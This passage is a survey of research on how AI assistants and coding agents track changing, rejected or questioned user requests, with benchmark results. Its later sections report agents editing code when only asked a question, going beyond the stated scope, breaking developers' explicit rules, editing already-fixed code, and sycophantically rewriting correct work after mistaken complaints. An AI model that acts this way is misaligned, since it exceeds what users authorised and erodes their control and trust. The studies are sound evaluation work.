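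Pushback covers corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work. A correction may mean that the agent made a mistake or that the user had a new idea. The labelling instructions give both "you changed the wrong file" and "on second thought, skip the tests" as examples. The no-pushback label is just as mixed. It covers "Now add a login page", which adds work, "why did you use a list here?", which is a comment, and "change the button color to blue", which is an adjustment. The 45.7 per cent therefore measures friction between users and agents, not how often users switch tasks.

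The pushback rate is also uncertain. Two people labelling 90 prompts agreed well (kappa 0.83), but the model that labelled the whole collection matched the agreed human labels on only 67 of 100 prompts. It matched on 79 of 100 when it only had to separate pushback from everything else. Baumann and colleagues chose it over a more accurate model because each judgement requires the whole session so far, which makes a large model expensive. If the chosen model is equally likely to mislabel pushback and other prompts, the true rate is about 43 per cent. If all its errors are missed pushback, or all are false alarms, the rate could be anywhere from 25 to 67 per cent.

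Developers seem to keep the same goal in most sessions. Baumann and colleagues classify each session by the user's dominant type. "Mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through, accounted for 4.6 per cent of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and 8.0 per cent of the others. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the goal and corrects how the agent pursues it. Because each session is assigned only one type, a single change of plan in a long session could go uncounted.

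Users often interrupt when an agent has finished a plan and is about to start work. The step an agent takes at this point makes up only 0.1 per cent of its actions, but 14.7 per cent of the last actions before an interruption. Showing the plan evidently gives users a good chance to redirect the work before any code changes.

The most common specific purpose of a prompt was to understand existing code or behaviour (18.2 per cent), ahead of creating new code (12.1 per cent). Nearly a third of prompts fell under "other". A request for an explanation usually doesn't change the code, so comments are probably much more common in these sessions than we would expect from the 1.7 per cent of positive feedback in WildChat.

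### Finding the boundaries

Topic segmentation divides a text or conversation into stretches that are each about one topic. Marti Hearst's TextTiling, published in 1997, compares the vocabulary of neighbouring blocks of text and places a boundary where the similarity drops sharply. Later versions compared numerical representations of the words' meaning instead, or scored how naturally one utterance follows another.

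Researchers often measure the errors with a score called Pₖ. They take every pair of turns *k* turns apart and check whether the program and a human annotator agree on whether both belong to the same segment:

Pₖ = pairs on which they disagree / all pairs

Suppose an annotator puts turns 1 to 4 of the hotel conversation in one segment, turn 5 in another and turn 6 in a third, while a program finds no boundaries. With *k* = 2, the pairs are (1, 3), (2, 4), (3, 5) and (4, 6). The program is wrong about the last two of the four, so Pₖ is 0.5.

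TextTiling does poorly on conversations. *CobSeg* (2026) reports that it has a Pₖ of 42.1 to 48.5 per cent on five collections, compared with 49.5 to 53.4 per cent for randomly placed boundaries. Chat messages are short, and related ones, such as "Find me a hotel in Lisbon" and "Is breakfast included?", may have no words in common.

Language models can draw on much more than shared vocabulary to detect a change of topic. In *Topic Segmentation Using Generative Language Models*, Mackenzie, Shah and Frenett (2026) treat each gap between sentences as a yes-or-no decision about whether the topic changes there. They found that these models can outperform existing methods but are not yet dependable.

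Detecting a switch is harder for an assistant than for a program that divides up a finished text, because the assistant has to decide before it sees the next message. In 2021 Xie and colleagues defined this problem as topic-shift detection, which means deciding whether the user's current message changes the topic from the preceding turns. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) tests whether recent models can do this from a prompt alone, and points out that much research on long conversations assumes that users never suddenly change the subject.

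### Segments and states together

A single record of what the user wants works badly if the conversation contains several unrelated tasks. Das, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *S3-DST*, therefore give each segment its own state. Their method produces a set of boundaries, and then a list of slots and values for each segment between them. A prompted language model does both jobs in one pass:

1. A program numbers the turns, tags the user's and the assistant's words, and lists the labels the model may use.
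2. For each turn, the model first writes a summary of up to three sentences.
3. It decides whether the turn has any topical relation to the preceding conversation. If there is none, a new segment begins.
4. It labels the user's intent and the subject area, using the same two labels for every turn in a segment.

The summary focuses the model on what the turn contains before it assigns a label. The labels cover four intents (seeking information, analysis, creation and open-ended discovery) and 49 subject areas, such as travel or cooking.

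Das and colleagues tested S3-DST on 334 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Chat from April 2023. They used GPT-4 throughout and compared S3-DST with IC-DST, an earlier prompting method that writes its answers as database queries. They also tested versions of S3-DST with one part removed. The last two columns give joint goal accuracy for two and three labels together. The figures are percentages.

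| Method | Boundary | Intent | Subject | Intent and subject | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3-DST | 89.9 | 73.7 | 64.3 | 47.5 | 45.0 |
| S3-DST without summaries | 88.6 | 71.7 | 62.5 | 43.8 | 40.8 |
| S3-DST with plain-text input | 88.1 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 46.4 | 43.3 |
| S3-DST without segments | Not applicable | 67.1 | 62.2 | 41.7 | Not applicable |
| IC-DST, adapted | 85.7 | 71.2 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 43.9 |

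Without segments, the model relied too much on each turn's own words and gave conflicting labels to turns from the same discussion. Without summaries, its accuracy was about the same on conversations of up to three turns but dropped by more than ten points on longer ones.

The boundary scores are less impressive than they look. Das and colleagues list an average of 1.51 segments per conversation, which would mean only about 170 switches in 2,308 turns. If that count is right, a program that marked the start of each conversation and never detected a switch would be correct on about 93 per cent of turns, a higher score than S3-DST's. Precision and recall for the switches would show whether the method finds them, but the paper doesn't give them for these conversations.

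The evidence that people agree on the boundaries is also thin. Three annotators labeled ten conversations, with 68 turns in all, and reached a multi-annotator kappa of 0.83. The first turn of a conversation is a boundary by definition, so ten of the 68 answers were automatic. If these conversations resembled the test set, the annotators had only about five real switches to agree on. Agreement on the subject area was higher, at 0.88, but the annotators chose from five options, one of which the researchers had already picked as correct or nearly so.

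S3-DST made almost no errors on DialSeg711, a public test of segmentation. Its Pₖ error rate was 0.9 per cent, compared with 17.9 for the best earlier method, 28.9 for IC-DST and 40.4 for TextTiling. But DialSeg711 consists of unrelated conversations joined end to end, and real users seldom change subject so abruptly. Das and colleagues consider the result unsurprising.

They also tested the prompt on MultiWOZ, after changing it so that the model repeats the user's words instead of summarising them and doesn't look for segments. The changed prompt scored 53.3 per cent on MultiWOZ 2.4, against 46.3 per cent for IC-DST with GPT-4. On MultiWOZ 2.1 it scored 45.1 per cent, which is also higher than the 38.7 per cent given earlier as the best prompted result of 2024.

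### Brief detours

*Twists and Turns* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) describes a memory system that uses a different rule. The system is meant to help models remember long projects, such as a series of experiments, in which people drop ideas and later return to them. It divides the conversation into units, writes a summary and a list of key facts for each, and retrieves the relevant units when someone asks a question.

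After every 20 user turns, a language model looks for places where the topic, task, question or piece of work changes. It reads only the user's messages, on the assumption that users normally steer the discussion. A new hypothesis, experiment or result starts a new unit even if the broad subject stays the same, but a follow-up question, a change of tone or "a brief detour that returns to the same focus" does not.

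The system then links each new unit to an earlier one. The main link follows the right-frontier constraint from SDRT, and extra links can connect the unit to similar ones elsewhere in the conversation. Unlike a list of segments, this structure can record that a user has returned to something earlier.

Qwen-3.8 27B answered questions about long conversations with 63.9 per cent accuracy when it used the system and 58.4 per cent without it. Accuracy fell to 60.5 per cent when Dai and colleagues removed the extra links. They never scored the segmentation separately. They could have, because a language model wrote their test conversations one planned step at a time, so they know where each step begins.

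The detour rule has a drawback for an assistant that must respond immediately, because a remark can't be identified as a detour until the user comes back to the earlier topic. In the hotel conversation, the user asks about the train to Porto in turn 5 and returns to Lisbon in turn 6, so a model that reads both turns together can treat the train question as a detour. If turn 6 had been "Book two seats for Friday", the model should start a new unit at turn 5. This delay does little harm to a memory system, which can organise its records afterwards.

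### Is a change of topic a change of task?

Topic and task often change together, but either can change alone:

| | The task stays the same | The user opens another task |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | "Is breakfast included?" | "Write my colleague an email about this hotel." |
| New topic | "What does the train to Porto cost?", from someone who is just curious | The same question, from someone planning a second journey |

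A perfect detector of topic changes would miss the switch to the email, and its output would be the same for both readings of turn 5. S3-DST would also have trouble with the email, which concerns the hotel and so belongs to the same segment as the search. The model would have to assign both a single intent, although the search is information seeking and the email is creation.

Even the topic of turn 5 is open to argument. *OnePred* (2026) has a label that fits it well, the associated shift, much like the one Fu and colleagues describe. This label and another, called application, together cover about 40 per cent of the transitions in its data, while more than half go deeper into the same topic. If many real changes are of this connected kind, a yes-or-no answer will depend heavily on how much connection the rule allows. Applied to turn 5, the rules would probably give these results:

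| Scheme | What it compares turn 5 with | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat count | Turn 1 | New request |
| ThoughtTrace | Turn 4 | Completely new request, or an extension |
| *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* | The earlier conversation | New, self-contained request |
| S3-DST | The earlier conversation | Same segment, since both concern a trip to Portugal |
| *Twists and Turns* | The current unit and the turns that follow | Same unit, once the user returns to Lisbon |

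In a preliminary analysis of 10,000 Bing Chat conversations, Das and colleagues estimated that more than 90 per cent covered several topics and more than half contained several intents. If every new topic began a new segment, conversations would average at least 1.9 segments, rather than the 1.51 found by the annotators. Although the samples differ, a likely reason for the gap is the annotators' strict rule, which kept a turn in the same segment if it had any relation to the earlier conversation.

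An assistant can treat a detected change of topic as a sign that the user may be starting a new task, but it shouldn't delete the old task on that evidence alone. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* offers some support for keeping the context when in doubt. When its experiments removed the assistant's earlier replies but kept the user's messages, the quality of the next answer stayed about the same for new requests. Follow-ups benefited most from having the replies. Mistaking a follow-up for a new task is therefore likely to harm the answer more than keeping replies the assistant no longer needs. The experiments don't show whether old requirements, such as the 150-euro limit, would carry over into the new task.

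## What happens when a user changes a request or rejects a change?

Language models do worse when a request arrives in pieces, even if the user never changes it. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues showed this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) by splitting instructions from existing tests into short parts. A language model plays the user and reveals at most one part per message. One problem asks how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long before the boy is ready for a snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later messages.

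Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on 600 instructions from six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Scores were 39 per cent lower on average when the instructions were split into parts and given over several turns. When the models received the same parts as a list in a single message, they kept 95.1 per cent of their performance on the original instructions, so the new wording explains little of the drop.

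The models also became much less consistent. Laban and colleagues ran every conversation ten times and compared the 90th percentile of the scores with the 10th. Splitting the instructions lowered the 90th percentile by 16 per cent on average but more than doubled the difference between the two percentiles. The models often answered before they had enough information, assumed the missing details, and then relied on those early answers even when they were wrong.

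Translation was an exception. Two models translated a document about as well when they received it two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, presumably because they could handle most sentences separately. A hotel search is more like the snowball problem, since a price limit the user mentions late can rule out everything the assistant has suggested.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have the same weakness. In 2026, Chen and colleagues tested eight models on many of the same split tasks. Average accuracy was 91.7 per cent when the whole task came in one message and 55.4 per cent when it was spread over several.

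### Building a conversation backwards

Tack and colleagues added users who change their minds. They describe what a user wants at turn *t* as

Iₜ = (fₜ, Cₜ, Rₜ, yₜ)

where fₜ is the task, Cₜ the full set of requirements, Rₜ the requirements the user has revealed so far, and yₜ the correct answer. The user's intent can then change in three ways:

| Change | Formal condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
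| Reveal | fₜ = fₜ₋₁, Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁, and Rₜ contains everything in Rₜ₋₁ | "It has to be near the river." |
| Revise | fₜ = fₜ₋₁, Rₜ and Rₜ₋₁ are the same size, and at least one revealed value differs | "Actually, make it three nights." |
| Switch | fₜ ≠ fₜ₋₁ | "Now find me a restaurant there." |

In a reveal, the user tells the assistant more about an unchanged request, while in a revision the user changes the request. There is no category for comments such as "Is breakfast included?" That question meets the formal condition for a reveal, because Rₜ can equal Rₜ₋₁, but Tack and colleagues describe a reveal as disclosing something new.

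Writing long conversations and working out the right answer to each would be expensive. Tack and colleagues avoid this by starting from a problem whose answer they already have and working backwards:

1. A language model separates the problem into a task and its requirements. These become what the user wants at the last turn.
2. For each revision, the model invents a different value for one requirement. The user gives the invented value first and later corrects it to the real one.
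3. For each switch, the model invents an earlier task that shares some of the requirements.
4. A program spreads the changes over the conversation and writes the user's messages.

For example, one problem asks for the name of an ancient village in a landmark that dates back to 1350. The user might first ask how long the landmark's trail is, then ask for the village but give the date as 1400, and finally correct the date. Every conversation ends with the original problem, so the original answer still applies. But only the last answer is scored, so a model can misunderstand an earlier turn without lowering its score.

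The messages also make the changes easy to notice. Most revisions and reveals begin with a phrase such as "Wait, I need to correct that" or "Wait, I forgot to mention", which real users often leave out. The simulated users never switch tasks until they have fully described the current one, so the test doesn't include a user who asks about a train halfway through choosing a hotel.

### Which changes cause the most trouble?

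The six changes behind GPT 5.5's drop in mathematics were two of each kind. Tack and colleagues also tested each kind separately. These are GPT 5.5's scores, in per cent:

| Changes during the conversation | Mathematics | Databases | Web research | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the whole task in one message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
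| Two switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| Two of each | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revisions alone did little harm. Tack and colleagues call switches the hardest kind of change. The results for mathematics and databases fit that claim, but in web research GPT 5.5 did far worse with reveals than with switches. The coding differences are too small to interpret because there were only 50 coding tasks, so each is worth two percentage points.

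Three other models, GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3, scored zero on coding after all six changes, but they may have run out of tool uses rather than lost track of what the user wanted. Each was limited to 100 uses per turn, and Tack and colleagues report that several models, including GPT 5.1, ran out. Fewer than 4 per cent of uses were for running or editing code, and the rest were for exploring it. DeepSeek V3.2, which was allowed 200 uses per turn, scored 76.0 per cent with and without the changes.

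The drop in mathematics seems to come more from the changes than from the number of turns. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0 per cent in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. It scored 87.5 per cent with three extra turns that repeated earlier messages, but 82.0 per cent with three extra changes instead.

Tack and colleagues also asked GPT 5.1 after each turn what the user currently wanted. It was right 96 per cent of the time in conversations with two revisions and 82 per cent in those with two switches. But identifying the current request isn't always enough to carry it out correctly. With two switches, adding a correct summary of the current request to each message raised GPT 5.5's database score from 65 to 75 per cent, still below the 80 per cent it achieved with the whole task in one message. The earlier parts of the conversation evidently still interfered.

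Training can help. After fewer than 50 training steps on conversations of this kind, the small model Qwen3-4B improved from 64 to 76 per cent on mathematics problems that changed during the conversation, and did no worse on problems given in one message.

### When the user proposes a change

None of these conversations includes a user who suggests a change and then decides against it, as in turn 6 ("Maybe Sintra instead? No, keep Lisbon"). Chen and colleagues designed the Intent-Eval test to study this, with 414 tasks in mathematics, coding, database queries and the use of software tools. For each task, they chose one requirement and wrote four versions of the conversation.

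In one task, a chef buys four bags of onions, each bag weighs 50 pounds, and a pound costs 1.50 dollars. The total is 4 × 50 × 1.50 = 300 dollars. With two bags it would be 150. The versions differ only in what happens after the user has given the number of bags. The last column shows average accuracy over all the tasks and eight models, in per cent:

| Version | What the user does next | Correct answer | Accuracy |
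|---|---|---|---|
| No event | Carries on with the weight and the price | 300 dollars | 55.4 |
| Clarification | Asks two questions about why the number of bags matters | 300 dollars | 51.0 |
| Accepted change | Suggests two bags, then accepts the change | 150 dollars | 49.9 |
| Rejected change | Suggests two bags, then rejects the change | 300 dollars | 47.4 |

The clarifying questions are comments because they don't change the task, but they still lowered accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. This accounts for more than half of the 8.1-point drop after a rejected change.

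Chen and colleagues also put each task into a single message. Average accuracy was 91.7 per cent for the original tasks and 90.9 per cent for the changed ones, so the changed tasks were about as hard as the originals. Accuracy fell to 85.1 per cent when the message stated the original task, proposed the change and then accepted it, and to 84.2 per cent when it rejected the change. The messages that reject the change are the most similar to turn 6, where the user suggests Sintra and drops it in the same message.

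The models behind these averages differed widely. Two of the eight, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, are much smaller than most current assistants, and they account for nearly half of the drop after a rejected change. The other six averaged 60.1 per cent with no event, 55.1 after clarification, 54.9 after an accepted change and 54.1 after a rejected one. For these six, a rejected change was barely worse than two harmless clarifying questions. But it did some harm even without extra turns, lowering their accuracy on single messages from 95.5 to 91.9 per cent.

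Claude Sonnet 5 showed another pattern, scoring 61.1 per cent with no event and 62.1 per cent after an accepted change, but only 54.1 per cent after the clarifying questions.

The harm from clarifying questions seems to conflict with Tack and colleagues' finding that repeated turns do no harm. However, their test used mathematics problems, where the questions in Intent-Eval lowered accuracy by only about 2 points, compared with 12 points in coding and none in database queries. The questions also prompt the model to explain something, which may add more material to the conversation than a repeated message does.

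### Why the answers go wrong

Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved with no event but failed after a proposed change. They automatically checked the wrong answers for content that no longer applied. The rejected proposal appeared in 59.6 per cent of the 748 errors after a rejected change, and the superseded requirement appeared in 31.0 per cent of the 649 errors after an accepted change.

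In one problem, Jairus earns 80 cents per task and Jenny earns 50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggested paying Jairus 90 cents and then rejected the idea. GPT-5.6 Luna still used 90 cents and reported a difference in earnings of 8 dollars instead of 6. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in another problem. The user had raised a car payment from 20 to 21 per cent of a pay cheque, but the model kept using 20 per cent.

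Chen and colleagues suggest that models treat whatever a user has mentioned as still in effect. These examples fit that explanation, but the percentages are weaker evidence for it. The check covered the whole response, including explanations, so an answer that correctly noted the rejection of 90 cents but then made an arithmetic mistake could also count. Comparing the errors with correct answers would show whether the old values are more common in the errors.

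In a test of four models, three of which had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, average accuracy fell from 47.6 to 32.2 per cent after the user rejected one proposed change and to 26.8 per cent after four. Four rounds of clarifying questions lowered accuracy less, to 39.5 per cent. When the questions came after the user had already decided on a change, four rounds lowered accuracy by a further 2.7 points if the user had rejected the change and 3.5 points if the user had accepted it.

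An assistant should keep values the user has rejected or replaced but treat them as inactive, because users sometimes return to them. *GitHarness* (2026) allows a change to start from an older version of the task, and *DuSE-Bench* (2026) includes requests about an earlier version of a document.

### Rejected proposals and the Table

Farkas and Bruce's Table is one way to interpret the errors, although Chen and colleagues don't use it. A rejected suggestion of two bags of onions, like Sintra in turn 6, goes on the Table and comes off without entering the common ground. A model that then calculates with two bags is treating a rejected suggestion as an agreed fact.

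On this interpretation, a rejected change should be easier for models to handle than an accepted one, because only an accepted change replaces something in the common ground. The models' average accuracy was lower after rejected changes, though for the six larger models the difference was under one point. This result suggests that the models don't reliably keep proposals separate from agreed requirements, but it doesn't directly test the theory.

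The wording of the proposals complicates the comparison. In the onion problem, the user suggests two bags and asks whether this makes sense. If the model replies that it does, both sides have arguably accepted the change, so a user who then says to ignore it would be withdrawing something already in the common ground. But if only the user can decide, as in Larsson's example of a customer choosing a flight, the change is still only a proposal. Turn 6 avoids this problem because the user rejects the suggestion before the assistant can reply.

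### Training a model to follow the current request

Models do much better when they receive the whole task in one message, and Chen and colleagues' training method, Intent-OPSD, makes use of this. It starts with two copies of the same model, a Teacher and a Student. The Student sees the entire conversation, while the Teacher sees only a message with the requirements that currently apply. That message gives the original task after a rejected change and the changed task after an accepted one.

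The Student writes an answer, and at each step both copies give a probability for every possible next token. Training reduces the average difference between these probabilities over the *n* tokens of the answer:

L = (JS₁ + JS₂ + … + JSₙ) / *n*

Here JSᵢ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two copies' probabilities at token *i*, and it is 0 when those probabilities are identical. Only the Student changes during training, and it later works without the Teacher.

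The table compares the method with ordinary fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the Teacher's correct answers. It gives average accuracy for four models, in per cent:

| Version | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No event | 46.1 | 55.6 | 59.4 |
| Clarification | 42.7 | 51.8 | 55.6 |
| Accepted change | 41.0 | 43.0 | 50.9 |
| Rejected change | 31.5 | 39.1 | 38.6 |

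Intent-OPSD raised the overall average from 40.3 to 51.1 per cent. Its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning was greatest for accepted changes, but it had none for rejected ones. The gap in scores between conversations with no event and those with a rejected change widened from 14.6 to 20.9 points. The training therefore seems to have made the models better at long conversations in general without fixing their confusion about rejected changes.

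Results also varied between tasks. Accuracy in using software tools rose by 21.5 points on average, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on mathematics problems after a rejected change fell from 37.9 to 23.3 per cent.

The method also depends on knowing which requirements apply at the end of each training conversation. Chen and colleagues know this because they wrote the changes themselves. With real conversations, someone would first have to work out what the user wanted, which is the problem the training is meant to solve.

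### Remembering a rule without following it

Models can also break a rule they still remember. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tests this with StateTrack-Bench, in which a user sets a lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then talks about other things. A reply passes only if it follows the rule and does what the user has just asked. Seven models had pass rates from 62.4 to 100 per cent.

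After each of the 79 failures, Zhu and Yuan asked the model to state the rule in a separate copy of the conversation, and it could do so in 88.6 per cent of cases. Excluding Gemini 3.1 Pro, which accounted for 47 of the failures, the figure was still 84.4 per cent. Asking an assistant to repeat the user's requirements is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow them.

Models handled changes better in a smaller test by Zhu and Yuan. In 35 conversations where the user changed or cancelled a rule, the models followed the old rule only once. The rules were simple, such as ending each reply with DONE instead of END, and didn't require the models to redo a calculation. But when the researchers added a reminder that still contained the old rule, the models followed that rule in 26 of the 35 conversations. So a written record of the user's requirements can do harm if the assistant doesn't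 keep it up to date.

### Does a wrong label matter?

An assistant that misunderstands what a user's turn is for may still give the user what they want in the end. In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) used EYT-Bench to test 17 models, which had to both label each user turn and reply to it. The benchmark has 12 labels for what the user is openly asking for, such as seeking advice or completing a task, but none for changing a task or commenting on it. At the end, another model judges whether the assistant has helped the user reach their goal.

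In one set of conversations, Seed 2.0 Lite labelled 8.7 per cent of turns correctly, about as often as random guessing, but helped the user reach the goal in 88.6 per cent of conversations. DeepSeek V4 Pro labelled 79.8 per cent of turns correctly and helped the user reach the goal in 78.1 per cent.

Problems with the labels may partly explain this. Several overlap, including "Seeking Advice" and "Decision Support", and the correct label comes from the language model that plays the user. The same model also judges whether the user has reached the goal, and may overrate conversations it helped to write. Most of the conversations are about advice and support, where a user who gets an unsuitable reply can explain again, which is easier than correcting a mistaken booking.

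## When is a question or a remark mistaken for an instruction?

A developer working with a coding agent points to a function and asks, "Why is this slow?" The agent replies that the function reads the same file on every pass through a loop, then rewrites the function to read the file once. Even if the explanation is right and the new code is faster, the developer asked only for an explanation and now has to read, test and perhaps undo a change.

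The question is a comment. The developer takes for granted that the function is slow and asks why, so naming the cause answers the question completely and leaves the task state unchanged. The developer may have been deciding whether the function was worth fixing, or planning to delete it next week. Still, people seldom ask why something is slow if they are happy for it to stay slow, so the question could be an indirect request, like "You're standing on my foot." The agent has fair evidence that the developer would like the function to be faster, but it is wrong to treat that evidence as permission to change the code.

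### A test made up of questions

Lim and Neo tested for this error with continuation audits. They took 100 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, cut each one off partway through, and had a language model play the user from there. In one scenario, the simulated user asks only questions, for up to three turns, and never asks for a change. Some questions are about method, such as "How do we deploy this application to production?" Others point to a possible fault, such as whether there is a better way to implement a feature.

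A second copy of the model that played the user judged what the agent did after the cut. It followed three steps:

1. Read all the user's messages, including those before the cut, and write down what work the user has authorised. Decide whether each message after the cut is a question or a request.
2. List everything the agent changed after the first question, such as files it edited, packages it installed or releases it published. Reading files and running tests don't count as changes.
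3. Cross out any change the user authorised. If any are left, the agent has acted on a question.

In the first step, "Could you add the retry logic?" counts as a request and "How would you add the retry logic?" counts as a question, although both are grammatically questions. Criticism of the code never counts as a request, even if the agent wrote the code. The judge also can't excuse a change for being small, correct or obviously welcome.

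Earlier instructions can make a case hard to judge. In one example from the judge's guidelines, the user tells the agent to carry out a plan and, partway through, asks whether several processes share one file writer. The agent answers and keeps editing. This is acceptable because the plan covers the edits, but the guidelines describe the case as borderline.

These are the results for the three models:

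| Model | Conversations in which it acted on a question | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 31 of 100 | 23 to 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 of 100 | 9 to 23 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6 of 100 | 3 to 12 |

In one conversation, the user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen a silent fallback instead of letting the run fail, and whether the code would create a duplicate task. Kimi K3 agreed with both criticisms and edited three files, adding a change the user hadn't mentioned. In another, the user asked DeepSeek V4 Pro how feasible something was. It replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

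The judge marked a verdict as a close call when the arguments on each side were about equally strong. Lim and Neo show the share of close calls in a bar chart but don't give a count. They had a person check ten of the conversations without seeing the verdicts, and the person agreed with the judge on seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documents while answering, and the judge counted these edits but the person did not.

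After weighting the sample to match all 300 conversations, Lim and Neo estimate that the person would have agreed with 55 per cent of the judge's positive verdicts. That would reduce the total from 52 to about 29, although ten conversations are too few for a reliable estimate. Lim and Neo keep the stricter count because their rule covers any file. The disagreement is about how much harm an unrequested edit does, since nobody had asked for the edits to the comments either.

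The audit tests whether the user authorised a change, not whether the user wanted it. A real developer who asks "Wouldn't that create a duplicate task?" may well hope that the agent will fix the bug. In the audit, a program instructed never to ask for action wrote the question, so there is no real user whose wishes could be checked. The figures therefore measure how often agents act without being asked, and a real user might have welcomed some of those actions.

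The comparison between models has weaknesses too. All 100 sessions came from Claude Code, so each model was continuing work that another had begun. The judge is also from the same model family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which may have affected that model's score. But none of the three models voiced any suspicion in this scenario that it was being tested.

### The errors users complain about

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked for errors in 20,574 real coding sessions, including some from SWE-chat. They had GPT-5.4 find episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. A second check discarded almost half of these for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of those and judged 93 per cent genuine.

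The agent misread what the developer wanted in 27.0 per cent of the episodes and went beyond the stated scope on its own initiative in 10.2 per cent. The most common problem, at 38.3 per cent, was breaking an explicit rule the developer had set. An episode could have more than one label.

These are shares of the episodes, not of all sessions, and amount to about 21 cases of misread intent and 8 of overreach per 100 sessions. Neither label covers only questions that an agent mistook for instructions. Many cases of misread intent begin with a real request that leaves something out, as when a developer asks for pagination and the agent builds infinite scrolling. Overreach is closer to the error in the audit, but it also includes extras that an agent adds to requested work.

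Tang and colleagues count an episode only if the developer objects in the conversation. After the unwanted rewrite of the slow function, the developer might instead restore the old code by hand, keep the new version because undoing it is too much trouble, or never notice the change. They leave such cases out because the logs can't reliably show them. The true number of unwanted changes is therefore probably higher, but the study can't show by how much.

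The opposite error, mistaking a request for a question, is even easier to miss. Suppose the developer did want the function rewritten, but the agent only explained why it was slow. The developer might then write "OK, fix it", which looks like the next step in an ordinary conversation. A study that relies on complaints to find errors would miss this one.

Most of the recorded errors wasted developers' time or reduced their trust rather than causing irreversible damage. Only 9.3 per cent of the episodes were visibly resolved, and in 91.5 per cent of those the developer had to correct the agent explicitly.

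### Acting when nothing needs doing

An agent can recognise a genuine request and still be wrong to act on it. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real reports of bugs that had already been fixed in the code. The agents could change tests, comments and documentation, but should have left the rest of the code alone. The five models made unnecessary edits in 35 to 65 per cent of cases.

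The agents often didn't try to reproduce the bug. Some found that the bug was already fixed and edited the code anyway. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, because most training tasks require a change. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer made no significant difference.

The wording of the instructions mattered much more. Gloaguen and colleagues also tested 150 cases in which an earlier attempt had only partly fixed the bug or had fixed it wrongly, so the agent did need to change something. The table gives the error rates of two models in both situations, in per cent:

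| Instructions | Edited fixed code, Sonnet 4.6 | Edited fixed code, GPT-5.4 mini | Left faulty code alone, Sonnet 4.6 | Left faulty code alone, GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 35.0 | 39.5 | 70.7 | 77.3 |
| Edit the code to fix the bug | 43.5 | 63.5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5 | 52.5 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or do nothing | 19.5 | 11.5 | 81.3 | 93.6 |

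Telling the agents to reproduce the bug reduced unnecessary edits only when the instructions also said that they were allowed to make no changes. But these instructions also made the agents more likely to leave faulty code alone, which both models already did in most cases. The instructions did not reduce the agents' success on bugs that nobody had tried to fix, so the harm seems limited to code that looks as if someone has already dealt with it.

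An assistant therefore has to work out what the user wants and check whether they already have it. If someone asks for a hotel near the river and the one on the screen is already there, the assistant can say so.

### When a user complains by mistake

A complaint is harder to interpret than a bug report because it may not mention a particular fault. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) studies how Gemini models respond when a simulated user wrongly objects to their work. In one example, the agent's code passes all 153 tests, but the user complains without naming a case that fails. The agent rewrites the code, and the new version fails three of the tests.

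Four of the models edited the code after 56 to 80 per cent of mistaken complaints. The samples were small, and the highest figure is 16 complaints out of 20. In a separate test, Bui asked models to judge whether finished code met each requirement, before and after a vague complaint. The complaint lowered their confidence by about the same amount whether the code was right or wrong. The models evidently treated the complaint as evidence of a fault, although it gave no evidence of one.

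Telling an agent to resist complaints can make it ignore valid ones. Bui tested Gemini 3.5 Flash on bug reports that arrived while it was still writing code. When told to stand firm unless the user offered new evidence, it made no edit after 6 of 11 valid reports. When told to review its own work first, it made no edit after 7 of 10. Without either instruction, it edited the code after all 14.

Bui instead proposes that the agent write down its main claims about the work, the evidence for each and its confidence in them before it reads the user's reply. If the user then makes a vague complaint about something the agent has checked, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent investigates it. If the agent was already unsure of the part in question, it makes the correction.

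With these notes, the four models edited the code after 23 to 50 per cent of mistaken complaints. In a test with reports and calculations, five models without notes together spoiled 54.7 per cent of the correct drafts after a mistaken complaint. This fell to 12.0 per cent when they wrote the notes before reading the complaint, but only to 45.3 per cent when they wrote them afterwards. A complaint apparently affects how a model judges its earlier work. This gives some support to listing the open questions before interpreting a message, although Bui's notes are about the quality of the work, not what the user is asking for.

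The notes can also make an agent too reluctant to change its work. In another test, a reviewer challenged one requirement after the agent had submitted its code. Gemini 3.8 Flash made no edit after 10 of 26 valid complaints when it used the notes, compared with 4 of 24 without them. It still finished more tasks successfully with the notes (26.4 per cent versus 13.5 per cent).

### What developers' rules ask for

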